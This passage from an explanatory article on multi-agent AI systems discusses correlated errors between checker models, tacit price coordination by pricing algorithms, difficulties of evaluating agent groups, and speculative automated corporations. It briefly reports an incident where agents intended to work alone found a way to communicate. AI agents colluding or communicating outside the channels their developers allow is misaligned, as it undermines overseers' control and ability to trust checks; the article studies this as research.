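Real models fall between these extremes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing at random among them would agree a third of the time. An AI model that checks another's work may therefore miss errors that it would have made itself. Using different models can help, but the 60 per cent figure shows that their errors still aren't independent.

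Agents can also act together without any agreement. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36 per cent after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms, which were not language models, had no explicit way to communicate. Each may have learned that rivals match a price cut. Testing one algorithm alone would not reveal this. A model that treated the sellers as one firm would have predicted the direction of the change better than a model of independent competitors.

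A whole group is hard to test properly. The number of possible situations grows very quickly as agents join, and the same starting point can lead to different results, so evaluators need many runs. If some of the agents belong to other organisations, an evaluator may have to replace them with guesses about how they work. Reid and colleagues prefer a shared test environment to which every organisation brings its own agents, though this requires all the organisations to take part.

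### When one agent is a good model

Many of these problems are easier to manage when one developer sets the tasks, controls how the agents communicate, and can shut them all down. The developer can make agents disclose what they know, limit their use of shared resources, and keep records when members change. For some systems, it makes sense to treat the group as one agent because doing so involves hardly any simplification. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which one agent passes the complete request to a specialist, often with only one agent active at a time, so little can get lost between them.

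The developer needs this control in practice. OpenAI ran every agent in the July incident and intended each one to work alone, but the agents still found a way to communicate.

Genewein and colleagues go further, suggesting that future AI agents able to match people across a wide range of mental tasks could form coherent group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with goals and representations of the world distinct from those of their members. Developers might design such groups, or the groups might emerge from markets in AI services. The members could exchange information very quickly. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only so many others, but an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee.

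Current evidence suggests that faster communication alone won't produce such a group. In one of the TeamGym experiments, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens (words or word fragments) increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent, but doubling the limit to 256 brought no further gain. The tax problems showed that giving every member more material isn't a reliable solution either. Making agents disclose their facts helped most in the hidden-profile tasks, and an automated company could build this into its procedures. But those tasks had only a few short facts, and a company would have to select from millions of documents.

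Genewein and colleagues also leave open whether copies of one model would gain much from working together, since human organisations benefit from members with different skills. The models in these experiments are much less capable than the agents Genewein and colleagues have in mind, so the results can't rule out their claim. The claim is most plausible for a company with one owner and good procedures for sharing information, and less plausible for a group of agents with different principals. Customers might be able to predict such a company's offers by treating it as one agent, but its owner would need a more detailed model to find out which agent had made a bad offer.
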